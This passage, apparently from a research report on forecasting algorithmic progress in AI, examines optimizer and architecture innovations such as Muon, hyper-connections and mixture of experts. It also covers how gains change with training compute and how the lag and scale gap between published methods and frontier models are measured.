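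*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company's newer models, gives a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight rounds. A weak direction with s = 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. With these coefficients, s does not settle at exactly 1, so DeepSeek finishes with two rounds of a gentler version in which it does.

Muon needed two changes to work well in large models. The first was weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The original version did not apply it to the weight matrices, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, added it in early 2025. Semenov and colleagues later found that Muon without weight decay got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew, while the version with it did well at every size they tried. Researchers who had tested only the original code would have concluded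 that Muon does not scale.

The second repair dealt with instability in attention. The model computes how much one token should attend to another by multiplying a "query" from the first by a "key" from the second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that these products can grow without limit in very large models, and training may then break down. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, tracks the largest product. If that product reaches a value S above a limit τ, the optimizer multiplies the weights that produce the queries and the keys by √(τ/S) each, which brings the product back to τ. With this addition, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released in July 2025.

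Other developers had to adapt the fix to their own designs. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a later model trained with Muon, describes early experiments in which QK-Clip repeatedly shrank a set of key weights faster than training could restore them, until they were almost zero. DeepSeek avoided clipping because its attention design let it normalize the queries and keys directly. This is close to QK-Norm, which fell just short of a notable gain in the Tencent study at 1.2 billion parameters. Such normalization is useful in very large models partly because it prevents a failure that small models seldom have.

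The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 10^25 FLOP, some 7,000 times the largest run in the Stanford benchmark. Muon works at that scale, but how much compute it saves there is unclear, because DeepSeek changed the attention, the connections between layers and the optimizer at the same time. The company says that Muon made training both faster and more stable, and stability may be reason enough to use an optimizer that is only slightly faster.

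### Hyper-connections, from failure to repair

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to its input:

x_next = x + F(x).

The plain x in this formula is the *residual connection*. It lets a signal pass through dozens of layers without being distorted. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, replace this single path with several parallel streams, usually four. If X holds all the streams, the rule becomes

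X_next = B X + C F(A X).

Here A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams. The model learns all three. The layer still works on one input of the usual size, so the extra arithmetic is small.

The Tencent study tested a simplified version of hyper-connections, with two streams and no learned mixing between them, because the team's shared code did not give the module access to the layer's input. This version lowered accuracy by two points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), measured what each part of the full method contributes. The learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the complete method. The Tencent result is therefore very weak evidence about hyper-connections as their inventors designed them.

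Xie and colleagues confirmed that the full version becomes unstable in larger models. As the original signal passes through the layers, it is multiplied by every B along the way. If each multiplication amplifies it by only 10 percent, 60 of them amplify it about 300 times. In DeepSeek's model of 27 billion parameters, the amplification reached about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped around step 12,000. Even so, the finished model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points.

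DeepSeek fixed this by restricting B to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signal, and the product of any number of such matrices has the same property. Rescaling the rows and columns in turn 20 times enforces this approximately, and it reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. The repaired version beat the ordinary model by 4.5 points on average. Four streams require far more traffic to and from memory than one, so training was 6.7 percent slower even after the engineers had rewritten much of the underlying software.

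The method's advantage in loss shrank only slightly from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek then used the method in DeepSeek-V4, which has more than 500 times as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter replication in which the idea had failed.

DeepSeek-V3 seems not to have used hyper-connections, although Zhao and colleagues state that it did and suggest that the method's benefit may appear only at that scale. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the constrained version of hyper-connections among its upgrades over DeepSeek-V3 and describes it as strengthening conventional residual connections. Xie and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of the conventional design. As far as the public record shows, the method first succeeded at or near frontier scale in DeepSeek-V4, and the evidence for that success comes from the constrained version.

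### MiniMax's return to full attention

A developer can also use a method in a large released model and later drop it. In ordinary "full" attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a model with 456 billion parameters that used a form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Its M2 model, released that October, went back to full attention in every layer.

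MiniMax's engineers explained that the mixed design had matched full attention on standard benchmarks in their smaller tests. They changed their assessment after finding that larger models with this design had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning, which those benchmarks had not measured. The software for linear attention was also less mature, so the theoretical savings were hard to achieve in practice.

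MiniMax's reversal left open whether other methods could reduce the computation that attention requires. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the record of earlier tokens, and many of its layers use only selected parts of that record. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. A forecaster who had ruled out all such methods after MiniMax's reversal would have been too pessimistic, even if right about the one MiniMax tried.

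### What success rate the evidence allows

In the 2021 study, 15 of 51 variants (29 percent) lowered the loss, and six (12 percent) did so without extra compute. In the Tencent study, two of 19 changes (11 percent) passed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters. One of those two (5 percent of the 19) also trained successfully at 3 billion, while seven of the 19 (37 percent) beat the single baseline run at that size. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 26 percent.

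A reasonable estimate is therefore that an architecture change supported only by its own paper has about a one in ten chance of producing a clear gain in another team's model of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Estimates as low as one in twenty or as high as one in three are also defensible. These studies don't measure how many of the changes that pass this test would also help at 10^26 FLOP. HybridNorm's failure between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters suggests that some of the remaining gains are likely to disappear, and MiniMax's experience suggests that some will disappear late.

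Even a success rate of one in twenty would justify a lot of testing. In the earlier example, a laboratory used 10^23 FLOP to test each idea and saved 5 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run for each one that worked, so it broke even at one success in 50. The overhang view can be consistent with the replication studies, provided that the successful ideas are still unused and their gains add to those the laboratory already has.

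Forecasters need to discount the size of a published gain as well as its chance of success, or they will expect too much. Optimizers reported to give a 2× gain achieved only 1.1× to 1.4× against a well-tuned baseline. Because gains multiply, the appropriate scale for comparing them is logarithmic, and on that scale this is 14 to 49 percent of the original claim.

A shared recipe probably makes the success rate look lower than it would be for a laboratory that wants a method to work. The recipe's settings come from experience with the standard design, so every new method is tested with settings chosen for its competitor. HybridNorm might have trained at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up, and a team that had already seen it help at 1.2 billion would surely have tried those changes. Shared code can also force a method into a form very different from the one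 its inventors designed, as happened to hyper-connections.

More importantly, a replication tests a method as published, while a laboratory can change it. Plain Muon and plain hyper-connections both ran into trouble as models grew, and both became useful after researchers found the cause and made a fairly small repair. Both would count as failures if judged as published, although the ideas behind them succeeded. But these cases are known because the repairs worked. Failed repairs would mostly have stayed private, so the success rate for ideas could be well above one in ten or close to it.

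## Whether gains grow or shrink with training compute

A replication measures a method's gains only at the scale tested. The Tencent team's largest runs used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP each, while a frontier model may use 10^26. This gap matters because the share of compute a method saves can change with scale. The speed-ups from new optimizers shrank as models grew. Other gains grow with compute, and they may account for most of the progress that researchers have measured since 2012.

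### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

Suppose that after training with C FLOP the old method's loss above the floor is A × C^(−a), and the new method's is B × C^(−b). With a compute-equivalent gain of f, the new method reaches the old one's loss on C/f FLOP, so

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f)^(−b).

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If the two slopes are equal, the gain does not depend on C and is *scale-invariant*. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method wastes compute.

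*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The exponent of C is then 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain from switching to the Transformer by about 1.9. A Transformer needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP. The gain is about 26-fold at 10^18 FLOP and about 1,200-fold at 10^24. Below roughly 10^13 FLOP, the same curves imply that the LSTM needs less compute than the Transformer.

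When a gain grows with compute, its size also depends on which model's compute is the starting point. A Transformer could match an LSTM run of 10^22 FLOP with about 340 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer run of 10^22 FLOP, because the Transformer reaches a much lower loss with that compute. Both figures follow from the same two curves, so a quoted gain means little unless the reader knows which model used the stated compute.

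### Where a decade of measured progress came from

Hans Gundlach's team fitted these curves while trying to explain why training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, as Epoch AI's 2024 analysis implies. The team took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

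Most of the gains were small. A gated activation function saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the positions of tokens saved 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5 percent difference. The larger gains included 1.67 for AdamW over an older optimizer and 1.87 for normalizing before each layer's computation instead of after it.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, predicts that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The team suspects that removing one component from a finished design does extra damage because the others no longer fit together, which makes each removed component look more valuable than it was.

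The changes the team tested explain less than a factor of ten at small scale, and the team estimated from other papers that the remaining innovations explain less than another factor of ten. Together they explain less than a 100-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold. The team therefore trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of broadly similar size, to see whether the gains changed with compute.

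The advantage of AdamW hardly changed with training compute. The paper also treats changes to the Transformer since 2017 as nearly scale-invariant, with a scaling exponent of 0.089 for the old design and 0.093 for the new one. Even this small difference raises the gain by about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. A measured gain of 1.33 near 10^16 FLOP would grow to about 3.5 by 10^26.

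The two large changes whose benefits depended on scale were the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that both should grow by about the same factor.

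Gundlach's team calculated the value of this correction from published formulas rather than by training models. By the team's equation, the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 7 at 10^23 and 130 at 10^26. No developer would have kept following such an inefficient rule at 10^26 FLOP, so the last figure mostly measures how much compute the old rule would have wasted if nobody had noticed the mistake.

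The latest version of the paper reconstructs a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023 and attributes 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Together, those two changes account for a gain of about 1,270-fold, and everything else accounts for about 2.6-fold. Earlier figures still circulate, including 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold by 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, announced it with a 91 percent share for the two changes, but that share applies to the 2025 total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis discussed below, also uses the 21,400-fold figure.

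### How far the reconstruction extrapolates

The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, counting six operations per parameter per token. On the fitted curves, a 3,360-fold gain corresponds to a Transformer run of about 10^22 FLOP, some 50,000 times larger. The curves fit the measured points very closely, but that can't show that the curves stay straight so far beyond those points.

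To test how much the slopes matter, the team made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of causes is much more secure than the total.

Poor tuning of the LSTM is a bigger risk to this comparison than a poor curve fit. The team started from a published LSTM recipe that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which matches the advantage the team measured for the Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Researchers spent years learning how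 to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might still narrow the gap or change its slope, as the paper acknowledges.

Results from 2017 provide a rough check at larger scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared the compute used to train the first Transformers with that of rival translation systems. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival that used about 23 times as much compute (7.7 × 10^19 FLOP). A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, performed similarly to a rival that used about 52 times as much (1.2 × 10^21 FLOP). Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and the larger rival was a group of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. Still, a gain of this size had appeared at a scale well beyond the range of Gundlach's experiments.

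*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of Epoch AI's estimate of a little under threefold a year, concluded by contrast that progress through changing scaling exponents was negligible. When its statistical models let the exponents improve over time, the estimated changes were very small. A model that allowed only this kind of progress predicted held-out data about as poorly as one with no algorithmic progress.

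That is evidence against Gundlach's account, but the historical data are poorly suited to this question. Nobody trained a plain LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, so no data point shows how badly it would have done. Compute and architecture also improved together, so a gain that came from using Transformers with more compute can appear in a statistical model as a gain from the passage of time. Even a very small direct experiment avoids this problem and deserves more weight as evidence about the direction of the effect.

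### Progress relative to an LSTM or a Transformer

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but never changing the recipe. By the paper's calculation, the gain relative to an LSTM would grow 63 percent a year, because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale. The gain relative to a dense Transformer would stay constant at a factor of two.

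Both rates are correct, but a forecaster can easily combine them wrongly. Suppose training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. In LSTM terms, effective compute grows by 4.2 × 1.63, or about 6.8-fold. On the LSTM's shallow curve, that lowers the loss above the floor by about 12 percent a year. Using the Transformer's own curve with 4.2-fold growth gives almost the same answer. But a forecaster who applies 6.8-fold growth to the Transformer's curve counts the Transformer's advantage twice and will expect a fall of about 16 percent.

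Estimates of G, the accumulated gain, from historical models need the same care. A rate measured against old architectures may reflect the growing value of an idea from 2017. If so, extrapolating that rate as though it measured new discoveries will overstate how productive the literature was.

### Mixture of experts and the size of its gain

The 0 percent figure in Gundlach's example depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts layers save a constant factor of two, which the team took from earlier papers and did not test. Other researchers have tested these layers over a range of scales, and their conclusions have reversed over time.

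*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that adding experts helped every model it considered but helped larger models less, a trend that would make the method matter less at frontier scale if it held. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) attributed this result to the design of the earlier experiments. The 2022 study had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger models, and had made each expert as large as the block it replaced.

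Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, varying the amount of training text and the size of the experts. In their fitted curves, the part of the loss due to limited text falls as D^(−0.147) with mixture of experts and D^(−0.127) without it, where D is the number of training tokens. The part due to limited model size falls slightly more slowly with mixture of experts, with an exponent of 0.115 instead of 0.126. The advantage of mixture of experts therefore shrinks when researchers enlarge only the model, but it can grow when they enlarge the dataset too.

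"Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts" estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. It projects that the advantage exceeds 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP, which is far beyond the scale of the paper's experiments.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a gain that grows with training compute, but a smaller one. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and predicted a compute saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To check this, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The smaller model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This is a strong check on the size of the gain at one scale, but it doesn't test how fast the gain grows.

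| Source | Training compute | Gain over a dense model | Change with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | any | at most 2× | constant, by assumption |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 10^20 FLOP | 20× | above 40× past 10^25 FLOP |
| Tian and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | over 7× | about a quarter more per tenfold increase |

Estimates of the gain differ even at 10^20 FLOP. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which kept the experts at full size, illustrates its results with a 40 percent saving in compute at that scale, or a gain of only 1.7-fold. Differences in the size and number of experts probably explain part of the disagreement. All these estimates count only arithmetic operations, so they leave out the memory and communication overhead that slowed the method's adoption.

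A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adds that under some conditions extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and not its exponent, so the gain would not depend on scale. But the experiments suggest that the gain grows modestly with compute. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trends that Krajewski's and Tian's teams found would raise the gain over a dense model by about 9 to 15 percent a year, far less than the 63 percent a year measured against LSTMs.

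### Data filters that stop helping

The gain from filtering training text can shrink as training compute grows. Training a small model with little compute uses only a tiny part of the web, so it should use the best part. With enough compute, training a large model uses up the filtered text and has to repeat the same pages, and the text that was filtered out becomes useful.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered text, using a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text, and trained models of various sizes for different lengths of time. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters seemed likely to help however long training continued. For models with 330 million parameters or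 more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any of the five filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. This hurt the smallest model, but the 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, usually did better with the scrambled pages than without them. The scrambled pages still contained information about which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model could apparently learn this without confusing scrambled text with ordinary text.

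Reaching the crossover takes more compute when more text is available. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text gave better results, and about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. They estimate that one standard filter would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP, which is ten thousand times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

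Filters should therefore keep helping for some years, but forecasters shouldn't expect the large gains seen in small models to carry over in full. That includes the twelvefold efficiency gain from better data in the experiment on very small models described earlier. A developer can keep some of the benefit by loosening the filter as compute grows. A paper that recommends one fixed, strict filter based on small tests is likely to overstate the filter's value at frontier scale.

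### Reinforcement learning and the ability of the base model

Reinforcement learning has an obvious reason to work better in more capable models, since it can only strengthen successes that occur. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and makes n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 1.6 percent chance. A method that looks useless can therefore work well after a modest improvement in the base model.

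In two studies, reinforcement learning generally worked better on larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned mathematical reasoning with less compute and fewer examples, though the advantage from additional size diminished and appeared to approach a limit. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model while it is in use. The method helped most in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. In models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it raised performance on two tests but slightly lowered it on two others when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right.

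Small models can still benefit from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Its average score rose from 9 percent to between 27 and 31 percent, depending on the reward used. The usual reward, which credits only exact answers, worked worst. Rewards that gave partial credit worked better, presumably because a weak model rarely gets an answer exactly right.

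A failed small test may show only that the researchers copied a large model's recipe without adapting it. Nobody has published a curve that converts reinforcement learning into a compute-equivalent gain across scales. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is rather likely but says the evidence is inconclusive. The shrinking advantage in the mathematical study is also a reason not to assume that the gain will grow indefinitely.

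### Sorting methods by their dependence on compute

If forecasters could tell in advance which gains grow with training compute, they could correct the results of small tests. Sanderson and colleagues call a method *compute-independent* if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little or does harm in small models and mainly helps large ones. They classify the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory by having parallel parts of the attention step share information.

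They then trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The figures below are compute-equivalent gains, so a value below 1 means that the method made training less compute-efficient.

| Method | Classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
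| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two methods classed as compute-dependent did become less harmful in the larger model. But the combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by about half, on a logarithmic scale, when the model doubled in size. If this decline continued, little of the gain would remain at frontier scale, although developers still use rotary encoding and normalization in very large models. The experiment tested only two model sizes, with a fixed number of training steps, so it can't show whether the decline would continue.

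The paper's table is also inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model. By the paper's definition, their gains should be at least 1, but the table lists 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful between the two sizes, which would support the classification more strongly than the published gains do.

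*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account by one of the researchers, suggests that compute-dependent methods supplied perhaps 99 percent of past cumulative gains. This broadly agrees with Gundlach's result, but it isn't independent evidence of a general rule, because the Transformer dominates both calculations. One very successful architecture is weak evidence of how the gains from an average new paper change with training compute.

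### How scale dependence can lower or raise a forecast

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that scale dependence can either raise or lower expectations of future progress. It can lower them because past efficiency gains depended partly on growing compute. Using the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155-fold gain developers would have made had they stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of the gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer. Someone forecasting a world in which compute stops growing should therefore expect slower algorithmic progress than the historical rate suggests.

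Other evidence suggests faster progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. But faster chips and software could explain part of that drop, as in Steven Byrnes's breakdown of a similar fall in cost. The figure weakens the claim that nearly all progress needed more compute, but doesn't refute it.

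The argument for forecasting faster progress is that past gains may not predict the gains from methods that work only at new scales. Forethought describes a separate pool of possible improvements for each amount of compute. Researchers can't explore a pool, or know how much it contains, until they can run experiments of that size. If AI systems began to automate research when runs of 10^32 FLOP were possible, they might find many methods that had shown no benefit at 10^27.

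A method whose gains grow with training compute is also harder to miss at larger scales. A clumsy implementation might lose nine-tenths of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If the full advantage is sevenfold, that implementation looks worse than the LSTM, but if the full advantage is a thousandfold, it is still a hundred times better. More compute would then help researchers recognize good ideas as well as run more tests. Forethought infers that governments would find it hard to hold back algorithmic discoveries while allowing training runs to grow. By the same reasoning, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of threefold yearly progress implies.

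The two arguments are compatible once a forecaster assumes a growth rate for compute. If compute keeps growing at about its past rate, the historical trend already includes both the growing gains from old methods and the new methods that each scale made possible. The forecast then needs no correction on average, although a new pool of methods could turn out unusually rich or poor. If compute growth slows, the forecast for algorithmic progress should fall, and if it speeds up, there is reason to raise the forecast.

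### What a small test can miss

Mixture of experts is an example of a method that fails in small tests but succeeds in larger ones. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with different numbers and sizes of experts. At 10 and 20 million active parameters, mixture of experts did not beat an ordinary dense model in any setting they tried. At 50 million and above, even the worst configurations often beat the dense model.

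The researchers suspected that the smallest models had received too little training. They trained the 10-million-parameter models on 20 times as much text and the 20-million-parameter models on five times as much, which brought their total compute close to that of the 50-million-parameter models. The results then resembled those of the larger models. More careful tuning would not have changed the results of the original small runs, so a team with only enough compute for those runs would have rejected one of the most successful architectures of the decade.

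The best size for experts, relative to the block they replaced, also shrank as models grew. It was a quarter to a half at 50 million active parameters and an eighth or less at 300 million. A laboratory that chose this ratio in its smallest models and kept it fixed would have underestimated the method's benefit in larger ones.

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by measuring a gain at several scales and extrapolating the trend. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson has raised this as an objection to the idea that important methods need frontier-scale experiments. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many gains that an academic group would never see.

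The accuracy of this extrapolation depends on how far it extends. Suppose a researcher measures the gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, with an independent error of 22 percent each time, and extends the line to 10^26. A 1 percent error in the loss above the floor is enough to cause errors of that size. Even if the true trend is perfectly straight, the result will typically be off by a factor of 2.7. For a laboratory that measures at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the factor is about 1.6. An outsider with only the smaller pair of tests may learn whether the gain is growing, but can say very little about how large it will be in a frontier model.

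## How the gap between papers and deployed systems is measured

People who compare AI research with deployed systems use "the gap" to mean different things. Some mean the years that pass before a developer adopts a published method. Others mean the difference in compute between a paper's experiments and a frontier run, or the difference in ability between the models that academics evaluate and the best ones on the market. One of these gaps can grow while another shrinks, so a forecaster can't use a number for one in place of another.

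### Adoption lag

*Adoption lag* is the time from a method's first paper to its first use in a frontier model. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations allows a rough estimate because it dates each original paper. Meta published its report on Llama 3 on 23 July 2024, and DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-V3 on 27 December 2024. The median time from a method's original paper to the report on the first of these two models to use it is about 2.3 years, and individual times range from zero to almost eleven years.

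But often an earlier model had already used the method. The table below compares the catalogue's dates with earlier uses of four methods: the Transformer; rotary position embedding, which marks a token's place in the text by rotating the numbers that represent it; grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several parts of the attention step share information; and multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

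| Method | First paper | Early use | Lag | Use in Barnett's catalogue | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-1, June 2018 | 12 months | Llama 3, July 2024 | 85 months |
| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 4 months | Llama 3, July 2024 | 41 months |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months | Llama 3, July 2024 | 14 months |
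| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months |

Neither set of lags quite fits the definition. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was not a frontier model, since training it took only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a figure of about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of its time, used rotary embeddings in April 2022, a lag of 14 months. Llama 2 was also well below the frontier of 2023. On public evidence, grouped-query attention took 14 months to reach a model near the frontier, seven times as long as it took to reach Llama 2.

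The starting date can be just as uncertain. Barnett dates rotary embeddings to February 2021, while other lists use the formal paper from that April. For multi-token prediction, Barnett uses a Meta paper from April 2024, but in January 2020 Microsoft researchers trained a model called ProphetNet to predict several tokens ahead. Counting from ProphetNet lengthens the lag from eight months to almost five years.

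*The Deployment Atlas*, an online catalogue from gentic.news, shows how much the measured gap can depend on which deployment is counted. Its longest gap is nine years, for mixture of experts, because it counts the method's use in Kimi K2.6 rather than in the many earlier models that used it. It lists a gap of 583 days as the "fastest deploy ever", but multi-token prediction went from Meta's paper to DeepSeek-V3 in 241 days. The catalogue is useful for finding cases, but a forecaster shouldn't take an average from it.

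The measured lag also depends on who wrote the paper. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and the median lag is about six months for those five, compared with more than three years for the other 12. DeepSeek may well adopt its own ideas faster, but it also chooses when to publish them. The "first paper" on one of the five, a memory-saving form of attention, was the technical report on DeepSeek-V2, a model that already used it. A lag of zero in such a case can't be used to estimate how long DeepSeek would take to adopt an outsider's idea.

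Lags also look shorter for recent methods, even if developers are no quicker to adopt them. When every lag ends with the same model, a method published a year later has a lag exactly one year shorter. Using the true date of first use only partly solves this, because slow adoptions of recent methods haven't happened yet. Suppose developers take three years on average to adopt the methods they eventually use, and each of these methods has the same chance of being adopted every month until it is. Ten years after publication, the average lag among the methods adopted so far would be about 2.6 years, but one year after publication it would be less than six months.

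The largest bias comes from leaving out methods that nobody ever adopts. Let q be the share of published methods that developers eventually use in a frontier model, and F(t) the share of those that they adopt within t years. The chance that a new paper's method will be in use within t years is then

q × F(t).

If q, the share of published methods that are ever adopted, is 5 percent and half of the adoptions take less than two years, a new method has a 2.5 percent chance of being adopted within two years. A forecaster who knew only the median lag might put that chance at 50 percent. To estimate q, a researcher would have to start with all the methods published in some year and follow them for a decade. Barnett's catalogue isn't enough because it covers only methods that were adopted.

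### Scale gap

The *scale gap* is frontier training compute divided by the compute used in the largest published test of a method. It measures how far forecasters have to extrapolate, which matters because the method's gains can grow, shrink or vanish with scale.

Barnett's figure for the original Transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest rival translation system in the comparison by Sanderson and colleagues, described earlier, used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 30 times as much. But DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system and one of the largest training runs of 2017, took more than 10^23 FLOP, which is at least 2,500 times as much as the Transformer. A forecaster in 2017 needed the smaller gap to judge whether the Transformer would improve the best translation systems, and the larger one to judge what it could do with the most compute available.

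Barnett gives a figure of 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention published in May 2022. PaLM, published a month earlier with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 4,000 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the uncertainty, because FlashAttention gives the same mathematical result as ordinary attention, so there was no reason to doubt that a larger model would learn as well with it. The open question was how much time it would save on a large cluster, and total FLOP is a poor measure of how well a paper has tested that.

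For methods of this kind, as for ZeRO, the number of chips is more informative than the number of operations. A related paper from 2021 used a negligible number of operations, but ran them on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. The hardware used for the original Transformer was less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Barnett's totals also understate most scale gaps, because they add up the compute for every model trained for a paper. The largest Transformer in the 2017 paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, a little over half of that paper's total, so using the largest run instead of the total widens the gap less than twofold. For a paper that reports a hundred equally large runs, the gap would widen a hundredfold.

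### Whether the scale gap is widening

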